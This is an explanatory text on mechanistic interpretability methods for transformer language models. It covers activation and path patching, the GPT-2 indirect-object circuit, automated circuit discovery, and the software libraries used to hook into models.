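The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the natural answer is "John". The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The analyst runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with the output it had on the clean prompt, and the difference rises to 2. The patch has recovered

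(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

of the gap. The head's output therefore carries much of the information that distinguishes the prompts. Patching can't detect what both prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

The direction of the copy also matters. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer. Copying one head's corrupted output into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, the first copy fails to restore the answer and the second disrupts it.

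A patched head can affect the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with path patching, which measures how one head, the sender, affects one later part of the model, the receiver. The program runs both prompts and saves their activations. It then reruns the original prompt with every attention head frozen at its saved value, except the sender, which takes its value from the other prompt. It records the receiver's resulting input, and in a last run it replaces only that input with the recorded value. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

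### Induction heads

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described one of the first understandable mechanisms in transformer language models, the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head raises the logit of B. This lets a model complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. When the model processes B, a previous-token head writes information about A, the token before it, into the residual stream at B's position. When A appears again, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to B and copies it. To identify induction heads, researchers feed the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The sequence has no grammar or meaning to predict from, so a head that attends to the token after the earlier occurrence,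 and raises that token's logit, is relying on the repetition. Wang and colleagues used 100 random tokens for this test.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts "Mary" in sentences like the one above. They called the task indirect object identification and generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other name.

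A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 heads. In the table, "John" is the repeated name.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
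| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and passes on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Takes over the copying if the name movers are missing |

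The researchers worked backwards from the output. For the second prompt in each pair, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and none was the right answer. They then used path patching from each head to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push the output away from the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

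Calling these heads "name movers" implies that they attend to the correct name and copy what they attend to. On average, they put 59% of their attention on that name. To test the copying, the researchers took the residual stream at each name's position early in the network, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. For name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

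The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", and patched the paths into the name movers' queries. This identified four S-inhibition heads, which send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The researchers separated the signals by patching in outputs from sentences where only one had changed. Reversing the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. The model therefore relies more on a pointer to the place where "John" first appeared than on the name itself.

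Wang and colleagues then traced the circuit back one more step, to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8% as much. The circuit uses the induction heads' outputs to locate the first "John" rather than to continue a pattern, so one label may not describe what a head does in every task.

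### Three tests of the circuit

Finding heads that affect the output doesn't show that the list is complete, so Wang and colleagues defined three tests. Each uses F, the average logit difference after ablating everything outside a given set of heads. M is the full model and C is the circuit.

A circuit C is faithful if its logit difference, F(C), is close to the full model's, F(M). The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. But a much smaller set of heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model. By this test alone, the less complete explanation would score better.

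Completeness catches such omissions. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task. Either one is faithful, but neither is the whole explanation. If the analyst removes the known circuit from both descriptions, nothing remains of the explanation while the model still works. The test therefore requires

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are 67 million such sets, so the researchers sampled them. Random sets and whole types of head gave small differences. A search that added heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several types and had no obvious interpretation. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this search, although it did worse than the full circuit on the other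 samples.

Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some circumstances. To test a head, the analyst first removes some other heads and then checks whether removing that head changes the result. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should lead it to the wrong answer. With that sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

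The explanation leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP other than the first layer's left the model able to do the task, but removing all the later ones together made it fail. The circuit describes how information about names moves between positions while the rest of the model keeps running.

### The reproduction and the backup heads

In August 2026, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues repeated part of this analysis in *MURANO* to demonstrate their software for combining interpretability experiments. They patched each head in turn while holding the others at their clean values. The same three name movers had the strongest effects in favour of the correct answer, and the same two negative name movers had the strongest effects against it. Names again appeared among the top five tokens in 96% to 100% of copying tests. The S-inhibition result held for only two of the three name movers. Patching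 the path into the queries of 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, but patching the path into 9.6 raised it slightly.

They then replaced the outputs of all three name movers, the heads that seem to produce the answer, with averages. The logit difference barely changed, rising 1% from 3.484 to 3.520.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that the result doesn't show that the heads are necessary. Wang and colleagues had been similarly surprised in 2022, when they ablated all the name movers and the logit difference fell by just 5%. They repeated their path patching on the ablated model and found other heads doing the copying. Six of these eight backup heads are in layers 10 and 11, so the residual stream they read no longer contains the output of heads 9.6 and 9.9. After the ablation, the negative name movers also pushed less hard against the correct name, and one of them, 10.7,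 began to push towards it.

A made-up example shows how these changes could cancel out. Suppose the name movers contribute 4 to the logit difference, the backup heads 0.5 and the negative heads −1, for a total of 3.5. After the ablation, the name movers contribute 0, the backup heads 3 and the negative heads 0.5, so the total is still 3.5. Such compensation probably explains the 2026 result too, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure the backup heads after the ablation. No one knows why the backup heads exist. Wang and colleagues suggest they result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them.

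The head sweep and the ablation are consistent because they measured different things. The sweep held the other heads fixed, so it measured what each name mover contributed in the normal run. The ablation let later heads change their output in response, so it measured how well the model performs without the name movers. A component may therefore contribute to the normal run even if ablating it changes nothing. A large effect can also mislead, because the component may only supply something that many tasks need, or the replacement value may push later layers outside their normal operating range.

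### Automating the search

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that most circuit studies followed the same routine. Researchers chose a task, a set of prompts and a measure of success, divided the model into parts, and then patched one connection after another to see which they could remove. Conmy and colleagues wrote a program, ACDC, that automates the patching.

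ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output. ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the remaining graph, which is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. With a threshold of 0.01, it would remove an edge if the substitution raised the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, but keep the edge if the divergence rose to 0.050.

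In one test, ACDC searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that other researchers had already found, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the earlier circuit, and they included all five of its component types.

ACDC was less dependable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, which had given Wang and colleagues noisy results. When the measure was the logit difference, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a component that harms the answer raises the logit difference. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. ACDC can also miss redundant edges. If either of two edges is enough on its own, it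 deletes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete.

These scores are also reliable only if the circuits identified by humans are correct. Conmy and colleagues point out that those circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. The indirect object circuit has 1,041 edges in this form, too many for anyone to have checked each one carefully.

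ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, which means about 32,000 runs over the prompts for GPT-2 small. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate. For an activation that is e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, the estimated effect on the measure L is

(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

One run on each prompt supplies the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so three passes cover all the edges.

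The estimate is a straight-line approximation, like the gradient-based attributions for images. Suppose L is the square root of the activation, and a patch raises the activation from 1 to 4. The gradient at 1 is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × 3 = +1.5, but the true change is +1. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found such errors in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. Estimated and measured effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the estimates were about double the measured effects on average. The KL divergence can't serve as L because it is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so every gradient there is zero.

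Even so, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered the circuits humans had found better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the exact size of their effects. Syed and colleagues got even better results by using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This keeps computation low and reserves the slow, exact measurement for the edges where a mistake matters.

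*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient-based training to learn which edges to keep. It worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of those that automated methods usually handled, and found circuits that matched the full model's performance on the task with 0.04% of its edges. In a model that large, such a circuit still contains a great many edges, and listing them doesn't explain what any of them does.

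### Agents that explain the parts

Haklay and colleagues gave this job of explanation to an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments. They told the agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), which components belonged to each of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, tested them with attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, and repeated this until it settled on a description, using 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

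The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses, but so did those of a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental data and asked for an explanation in one go. The agent designed sensible new prompts, such as sentences with companies in place of people, but this did not count toward its score.

The published answers were also not always reliable. One study had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, another small language model, a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

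Memory was a more serious problem. When asked about the indirect object circuit without being given any experimental results, Claude listed its types of head and gave the correct layer and number for all the name movers and S-inhibition heads. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of noise and dropped clearly once the scrambled part exceeded 70%. The evidence evidently mattered, but either memory or an ability to filter out noise could explain the steady accuracy at lower levels. Newer models will have been trained on even more text about these circuits, so the same six tasks become less useful as a test with each generation.

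Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads in a circuit and scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. For the indirect object circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. But on a task about coloured objects, the human grouping scored only 0.02. Researchers can use the check to compare several runs of an agent, but not to establish whether the description of a group is correct.

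### Two ways to be misled

Patching a whole head is imprecise if the head carries several features, so researchers also patch single directions within a layer's activations, often after searching for the direction with the largest effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that when such a patch succeeds, it can do so by creating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

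An example with two neurons shows how patching along a single direction can mislead. Neuron 1 is 4 on prompts about Mary and 0 on prompts about John, but it doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 does affect the output, but it is 0 on all these prompts. Copying both neurons from a Mary prompt into a John prompt changes their values from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal direction, in which both neurons rise equally, changes their values to (2, 2), because that is the part of (4, 0) that lies along the diagonal. The output then changes because the patch has used the difference in neuron 1 to activate neuron 2. As a result, the diagonal direction wrongly appears to represent the name.

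Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in GPT-2 small, both on the indirect object task and in the recall of facts. For the indirect object task, they also found a direction they considered genuine, where the earlier circuit analysis had led them to expect one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the two-neuron case remains possible. An analyst can check for it with little extra work by also patching the whole layer. If patching the whole layer has no effect but patching one direction within it does, the analyst needs more evidence for that direction.

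The other warning, from the OmniLens experiments, is about where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to measure how strongly different parts of a model pointed towards toxic words. They then subtracted a "toxicity" direction at each type of location and measured the change in the output's toxicity. In a model with 8 billion weights, the MLP outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but changing them reduced the output's toxicity the most. The MLP inputs showed a lot of toxicity, and changing them made the output more toxic.

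Across the six kinds of place, the rankings for visibility and for effect had a correlation of −0.43. With only six items, this could easily be chance, and it comes from a single behaviour, toxicity. The lens was a useful guide in another experiment, where the researchers used it to choose the layer at which to add missing facts to the model's activations, to help it answer questions that require two steps of reasoning. At a deliberately strong setting, the chosen layer gave 61% of the best possible improvement in the 8-billion-weight model, compared with 34% for always using the last layer. The toxicity result is still reason enough to test an intervention at several places before settling on the one where the lens shows the behaviour most clearly.

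## What software does it take to look inside a model and change it?

Activation patching and the logit lens both need code that reads the numbers at a chosen point in a running model, and patching also needs to replace them. A researcher can write this code from scratch for each experiment, but a mistake in it often produces plausible numbers instead of an error message. With a shared library, many people use the same code and can find its mistakes.

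### Lucid

In March 2018, Google researchers released Lucid, a library for feature visualisation, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid replaced the DeepDream code and has parts that users can change separately. The objective specifies what to maximise, such as channel 476 of the layer mixed4a. The image parameterisation determines how the program stores the picture, for example as pixels or as the rescaled waves used in preconditioning. The transformations make small random changes to the picture before each step.

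The user can get several different pictures of one channel by adding a diversity term to the objective, or a transparent background by changing the parameterisation, without changing the other parts. Varying one choice while holding the rest fixed makes it easier to compare pictures fairly. Each part has default settings, so one line of code that names a model and a channel is enough to make a picture.

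The researchers also published notebooks, which are documents that mix text with code. The notebooks ran in Colab, a Google service that executes code on Google's computers and shows the results in the browser. Readers could reproduce the article's pictures by clicking a button, without installing anything.

Each notebook installed a fixed version of Lucid but used whatever version of TensorFlow came with Colab. Lucid's developers never added support for TensorFlow 2. For a while, Lucid's README advised users to add a line to a notebook to select TensorFlow 1. Colab later withdrew that option, and the people who maintain a fork (a separate copy) of Lucid had to adapt the code to TensorFlow 2.

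Many researchers had meanwhile moved to PyTorch. Volunteers rewrote Lucid in PyTorch as Lucent and recreated some of the notebooks, though they still called Lucent "pre-alpha". Another developer built Luna, a similar package for TensorFlow 2. Rewriting also carries risks, as Gorton found when Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 behaved differently from the original.

Lucid is no longer maintained. The software directory ecosyste.ms lists its GitHub repository as archived (read-only), with 85 open issues and a last change on 6 February 2023. Lucent still uses the idea of separate parts, but the original notebooks depended on a framework version that Lucid's volunteers didn't control.

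### Garçon

PyTorch lets a researcher attach a hook to a model. A hook is code that runs when the computation reaches a named point and can read or replace the activation there. This works well in a notebook if the model fits on one graphics processor (GPU). The largest language models need several computers, and a notebook runs on only one.

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how Anthropic dealt with this. The company's tool, Garçon, runs the model on a server, and the researcher connects to it from a notebook. To start a server, the researcher gives it a name and the location of the model's saved weights. Garçon determines the model's configuration and the number of GPUs automatically.

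The server offers a list of named probe points, such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation" for the output of the neurons in layer 4. The researcher writes a function and attaches it to one of these points. When the model reaches that point, the server calls the function with the activation and a place to save data. The model then continues with the activation the function returns, or with the original if it returns nothing. The same mechanism can therefore record, ablate or patch a neuron, and it also works on gradients in a backward pass.

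These functions are ordinary Python code. The notebook packages them with a library called cloudpickle and sends them to the server, so researchers can run new experiments without changing the server's software. The server runs one process for each GPU. One process receives the request and passes it to the others, all of them carry it out in step, and the first collects the results, so the researcher doesn't need to know which computer holds each layer.

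Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing software for running large models. Another laboratory would have had to build much of that software first.

Anthropic's researchers came to use Garçon for nearly all their interpretability work, even for models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because it saved time. Loading even a medium-sized model onto a GPU takes a while, but a Garçon server can keep a popular model loaded for several people to share. Elhage and colleagues call the delay before a new experiment's first graph the "time to first plot", a term from users of the programming language Julia. They think deep-learning engineers often overlook this delay because training takes so much longer. It matters more in exploratory work, where researchers use each plot to choose the next experiment.

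The probes were somewhat awkward to use because, to see one activation, a researcher had to create a probe, run the model and then fetch the recording. Elhage and colleagues compared this interface to assembly language, the low-level code on which programmers build more convenient languages, and added a simpler version for studying one text at a time.

### Deciding what to save

A more convenient design would save every activation and let the researcher look through them afterwards. The amount of data rules this out for large models. Take an invented model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and 28,672 neurons in each layer. At 2 bytes per number, saving the residual stream after every layer for one million tokens takes

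80 × 8,192 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 TB

Saving every neuron's activation takes another 4.6 TB. Garçon therefore captures only what a probe requests.

Even then, the researcher may need only a summary of the activation, such as its overall magnitude. One 2-byte number per layer and token comes to 160 MB instead of 1.3 TB. The probe function runs on the server, so it can calculate this number there and send back only the result.

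The server can also keep running totals. To find the ten tokens in a large dataset that activate each neuron most, a probe can keep a list for each neuron of its ten highest activations so far. If the lowest on the list is 3.1 and a new token produces 4.0, the new token replaces it. Each entry needs about 12 bytes, 4 for the activation and 8 for the token's location in the dataset, so the lists for the whole model take

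80 × 28,672 × 10 × 12 bytes ≈ 275 MB

The lists stay the same size even over a billion tokens. Elhage and colleagues estimate that sending every activation back to the notebook would make this kind of calculation orders of magnitude slower.

The drawback is that the researcher has to decide what to keep before the run. A list of the strongest examples leaves out moderate activations, where people were much worse at predicting the responses of image networks. A random sample of ten examples per neuron would take no more space, but the researcher has to plan to collect it.

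### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Garçon, left Anthropic to do independent research. He was frustrated to find plenty of open-source software for training and using models but very little for examining their internals. In 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, whose core features draw heavily on Garçon's interface.

Most researchers get open language models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and maintains Transformers, the code library that runs them. In Transformers, each family of models has its own code and its own names for the parts. Nanda's library, TransformerLens, instead uses a single transformer implementation for many models. It loads a model's original weights and converts them to its own format, so a researcher can run the same analysis on another supported model by changing the model's name.

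One call returns the logits and all the activations, a convenient design that Garçon's developers had rejected. It is practical for a small model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, so storing the stream after every layer for 1,000 tokens takes only about 37 MB at 4 bytes per number.

By default, TransformerLens also rewrote the weights to make it easier to split a logit into contributions from different components. Layer normalisation ends by multiplying each number in the stream by a learned factor. If that factor is 2 and the next weight is 3, the library can remove the factor and store a weight of 6. The library also shifted the logits so that their average was zero, which turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 2, 0 and −2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

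In exact arithmetic, the rewritten model computes the same probabilities as the original. But computers round their results, and changing the order of operations changes the rounding errors. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5003, a tiny error can reverse their order and send the token to a different one. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a test of one such model, Mixtral, at half precision, the logits' errors relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is very small compared with the logit difference of 3.56 in the indirect object task, but a small standard deviation doesn't rule out a few large errors on tokens sent to the wrong expert.

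The single implementation also made TransformerLens's code hard to read, because the same files had to handle the peculiarities of every model. In TransformerLens's *Getting Started*, Nanda calls this a significant downside and directs newcomers to a separate, simpler version of GPT-2. Converting models also takes extra memory. Poupart (2025) found in *TDHook* that this overhead scaled poorly with model size, though Poupart develops a competing library.

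The alternative is to leave the original code in place and wrap it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes nnsight, a library that can do this with any PyTorch model. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a marked block of code. The version in the paper records these operations in a graph, starts the model when the block ends, and executes each operation when the model reaches the relevant part. It then discards every intermediate value the researcher hasn't asked to save.

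One example runs a model on two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The code replaces layer 5's output at the last token of "Louvre" with its output at the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the second sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Both prompts run in a single batch, so the experiment needs only one forward pass.

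Because nnsight delays execution, it can check an experiment before running it. It does this by sending the model placeholders that have the shape of real activations but contain no data. If the code tries to add a list of 4,096 numbers to a stream of 8,192, the researcher sees the error without waiting for a large model to run. But each operation runs later than the line that defines it, which can make other errors harder to trace. *vLLM-Lens*, which presents a newer tool, reports that nnsight's graphs were difficult to debug.

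The graph can also run on remote machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs. Adding `remote=True` to the code sends the graph to NDIF, which returns only the saved values. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about 1 TB of GPU memory, which few university groups could afford to reserve. With NDIF, researchers can test an experiment on a small model locally and then run it on a large one, provided NDIF hosts that model.

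Garçon's server runs any Python code it receives, which is reasonable among colleagues but risky on a service open to strangers. In the 2024 design, NDIF received a description of the graph in a fixed format, so it did not have to run arbitrary code.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested activation patching and attribution patching on models with up to 70 billion weights and found little difference in speed between the libraries. They advised researchers to choose a library for its usability and features instead.

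Wrapping preserves the model's own numbers and lets researchers use a new model as soon as someone publishes its PyTorch code, but they have to learn the names each model uses for its parts. For example, the list of layers is "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in LLaMA.

The original code can also change. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed what the layers of Qwen and Llama models return. Before the update, each layer returned a tuple, a short list whose first item was the activations for the whole batch of prompts. Afterwards, each layer returned the activations directly, so code that asked for the first item got the activations for only the first prompt. Because the result was still a valid set of numbers, many experiments went wrong without an error message.

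### Common names for the original code

Dumas wrote nnterp to give the corresponding parts of different models the same names without modifying the models. It is a thin wrapper around nnsight in which "layers_output[5]" refers to the output of the layer at index 5, whether the model is GPT-2, LLaMA or Gemma. It also returns activations in the same form whether or not the model puts them in a tuple. Dumas tested it on more than 50 model variants.

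Every time nnterp loads a model, it runs a few checks:

- the activations have the expected shapes;
- attention proportions add up to one, if the researcher has asked for them;
- changing an activation changes the output;
- skipping layers has effects only where it should.

These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it came out. They take little effort and target faults that produce wrong but believable numbers, but Dumas warns that they don't prove a model is set up correctly. Access to attention proportions is particularly fragile because nnterp finds them by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, which may change.

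TransformerLens has since adopted a similar design. Its maintainer, Jonah Larson, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that adding models had become the library's biggest problem. Every new architecture had to fit the common implementation, so support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's own code through a layer called TransformerBridge. For each architecture, an adapter records which part is the attention, which is the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks with standard names. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at its release, while the bridge started with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Tests compare each adapter's outputs with the original model's.

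The bridge keeps the original weights unless the researcher asks for the old rewriting, so an existing analysis can give different numbers after the switch even though the hook names still work. TransformerLens's migration guide recommends turning on a "compatibility mode" if the analysis relies on the rewritten weights, as methods that split logits into contributions often do.

The old implementation still works in version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. They have also suspended its acceptance tests because of a fault in the testing system. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that changes to the old code are therefore essentially untested at that level. Researchers who want to rerun an old notebook should record which version of the library it used. Recording the version was not enough for Lucid, because the framework it depended on changed too.

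An experiment may use one library to record activations, another to rank components and a third to change them, and each may have its own names and data formats. Murano, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used to repeat the indirect object analysis, addresses this by making each operation a step that lists the results it needs and the results it produces. Before running a step, the program checks that the required results exist. It also warns the user if two steps in a pipeline would save results under the same name, because the later result would replace the earlier one.

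Steps that pass components to one another identify them by addresses in a common format. For example, "L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1" means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. A step that ranks heads can pass their addresses to a step that patches those heads, though not every operation accepts every kind of address.

The core of the head-by-head patching experiment took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure how long people take to write the code or how many mistakes they make. Shorter code relies on more hidden code. Murano uses nnterp, which uses nnsight, which runs Hugging Face's code in PyTorch, and a change at any of these levels can alter a result. Murano uses only one GPU by default, and TransformerLens's bridge was released without the old options for spreading a model over several.

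### Models split across GPUs

Software built for fast text generation takes shortcuts that interfere with hooks. One is the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values from earlier positions so that the model processes only the newest token. A hook written to process the whole text therefore receives a single position. To change the activation at the third token, the hook has to act while the model is processing that token. At later steps, the model reads the stored keys and values for that token, and changing the current activation doesn't affect them.

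Tensor parallelism also complicates hooks, because it splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. With four GPUs, each holds 7,168 of the invented model's 28,672 neurons per layer. If the numbering starts at zero, neuron 10,000 is number 2,832 on the second GPU, and a hook on the first GPU can't access it.

Each GPU also computes only part of what the layer adds to the residual stream, and the GPUs then add their parts together. If two GPUs compute 3 and −1 as their parts of one number, the correct value is 2, but a hook placed before the addition reads 3 or −1. If a researcher adds a vector to every part before the addition, the total includes that vector once for each GPU. After the addition, every GPU has the same copy of the stream, so a researcher can read any one copy but has to make any change to all of them.

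Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, present a way to apply the logit lens under these conditions. At each step, their program saves the newest token's activations from every chosen layer. Once the text is complete, it joins these into a full record and converts them to logits in one batch. For 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, the record takes

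1,500 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.97 GB

or about 5.9 GB if the program saves the outputs of the attention, the MLP and the whole layer. Saving logits instead would take about 16 times as much, because the vocabulary of the Llama model they used has about 128,000 tokens.

The program saves more space by keeping only the few highest logits, then calculates probabilities as if no other tokens existed. This can make a layer's prediction look far more certain than it is. If the three highest logits are 2, 1 and 0, the program displays probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, even if the three tokens' combined probability in the full vocabulary is only 5%.

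Desai and colleagues report that their program generates about 20 tokens per second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 while recording every layer, using four GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Their headline result, a speed-up of up to 41 times, comes from the 8-billion-weight version. On that model, their program took 4 seconds to produce 100 tokens. The older program they compared it with took 166 seconds because it ran the model again for each layer. They could not run the older program on the larger model.

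The figures for the 70-billion-weight model need independent confirmation. For a run of 1,500 tokens, the text gives a time of 75 seconds, which matches the reported 20 tokens per second, but a table gives 61.3 seconds. The caption of another table of speeds still contains a note to replace "dummy values" with measured results. A table of steering experiments lists layers 35 and 62 for the 8-billion-weight model, which has only 32 layers. The storage calculation doesn't depend on any of these measurements, and the method of saving now and converting later is sound. But the paper doesn't compare speeds with and without recording, so its claim that recording doesn't slow the model down lacks direct support.

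Other developers have added similar access to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. nnsight gained support for vLLM's tensor parallelism in December 2025. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that reads or changes the activations a user lists in a configuration file. *vLLM-Lens*, announced in April 2026, works on models spread over several computers.

A serving program processes tokens from many requests together, so the tool has to track which tokens belong to which request. If three requests contribute 5, 1 and 8 tokens, the model receives 14 positions, and a change meant for the third request must affect only the last eight. *vLLM-Lens* reads these boundaries from vLLM's own records. In one test, it ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) on 371 samples. With Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, this took under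 four and a half minutes on four computers.

In another test, *vLLM-Lens* generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model on one GPU while saving the residual stream at a single layer. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version at the time and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without any recording. The developers acknowledge that they had tuned their tool on the same computers and that a forthcoming version of nnsight matched it on one GPU. The tool also trades flexibility for speed by giving access only to the residual stream, so a researcher who wanted to patch a single attention head would have to add that hook or use another library.

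Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain why hooks slow these programs down. To save time, the programs record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it without returning to Python. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it forces them onto a slower path. Their library, DMI-Lib, makes the hook a GPU operation that can be part of the recording. The hook copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves it to the computer's main memory. This slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8%. If the model produces activations faster than the connection between the two memories can carry them, the user must choose between slowing the model down and losing some of the data.

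Yu and colleagues also found that reading an activation can slightly change the model's output. GPU software often combines several operations and keeps the intermediate results at high precision. A hook between two of these operations makes the software round the intermediate result to the model's usual 16-bit format, which turns 1.003, for example, into 1. In their test on a small Qwen model, most hooks left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it, but no hook did when the model ran at 32-bit precision.

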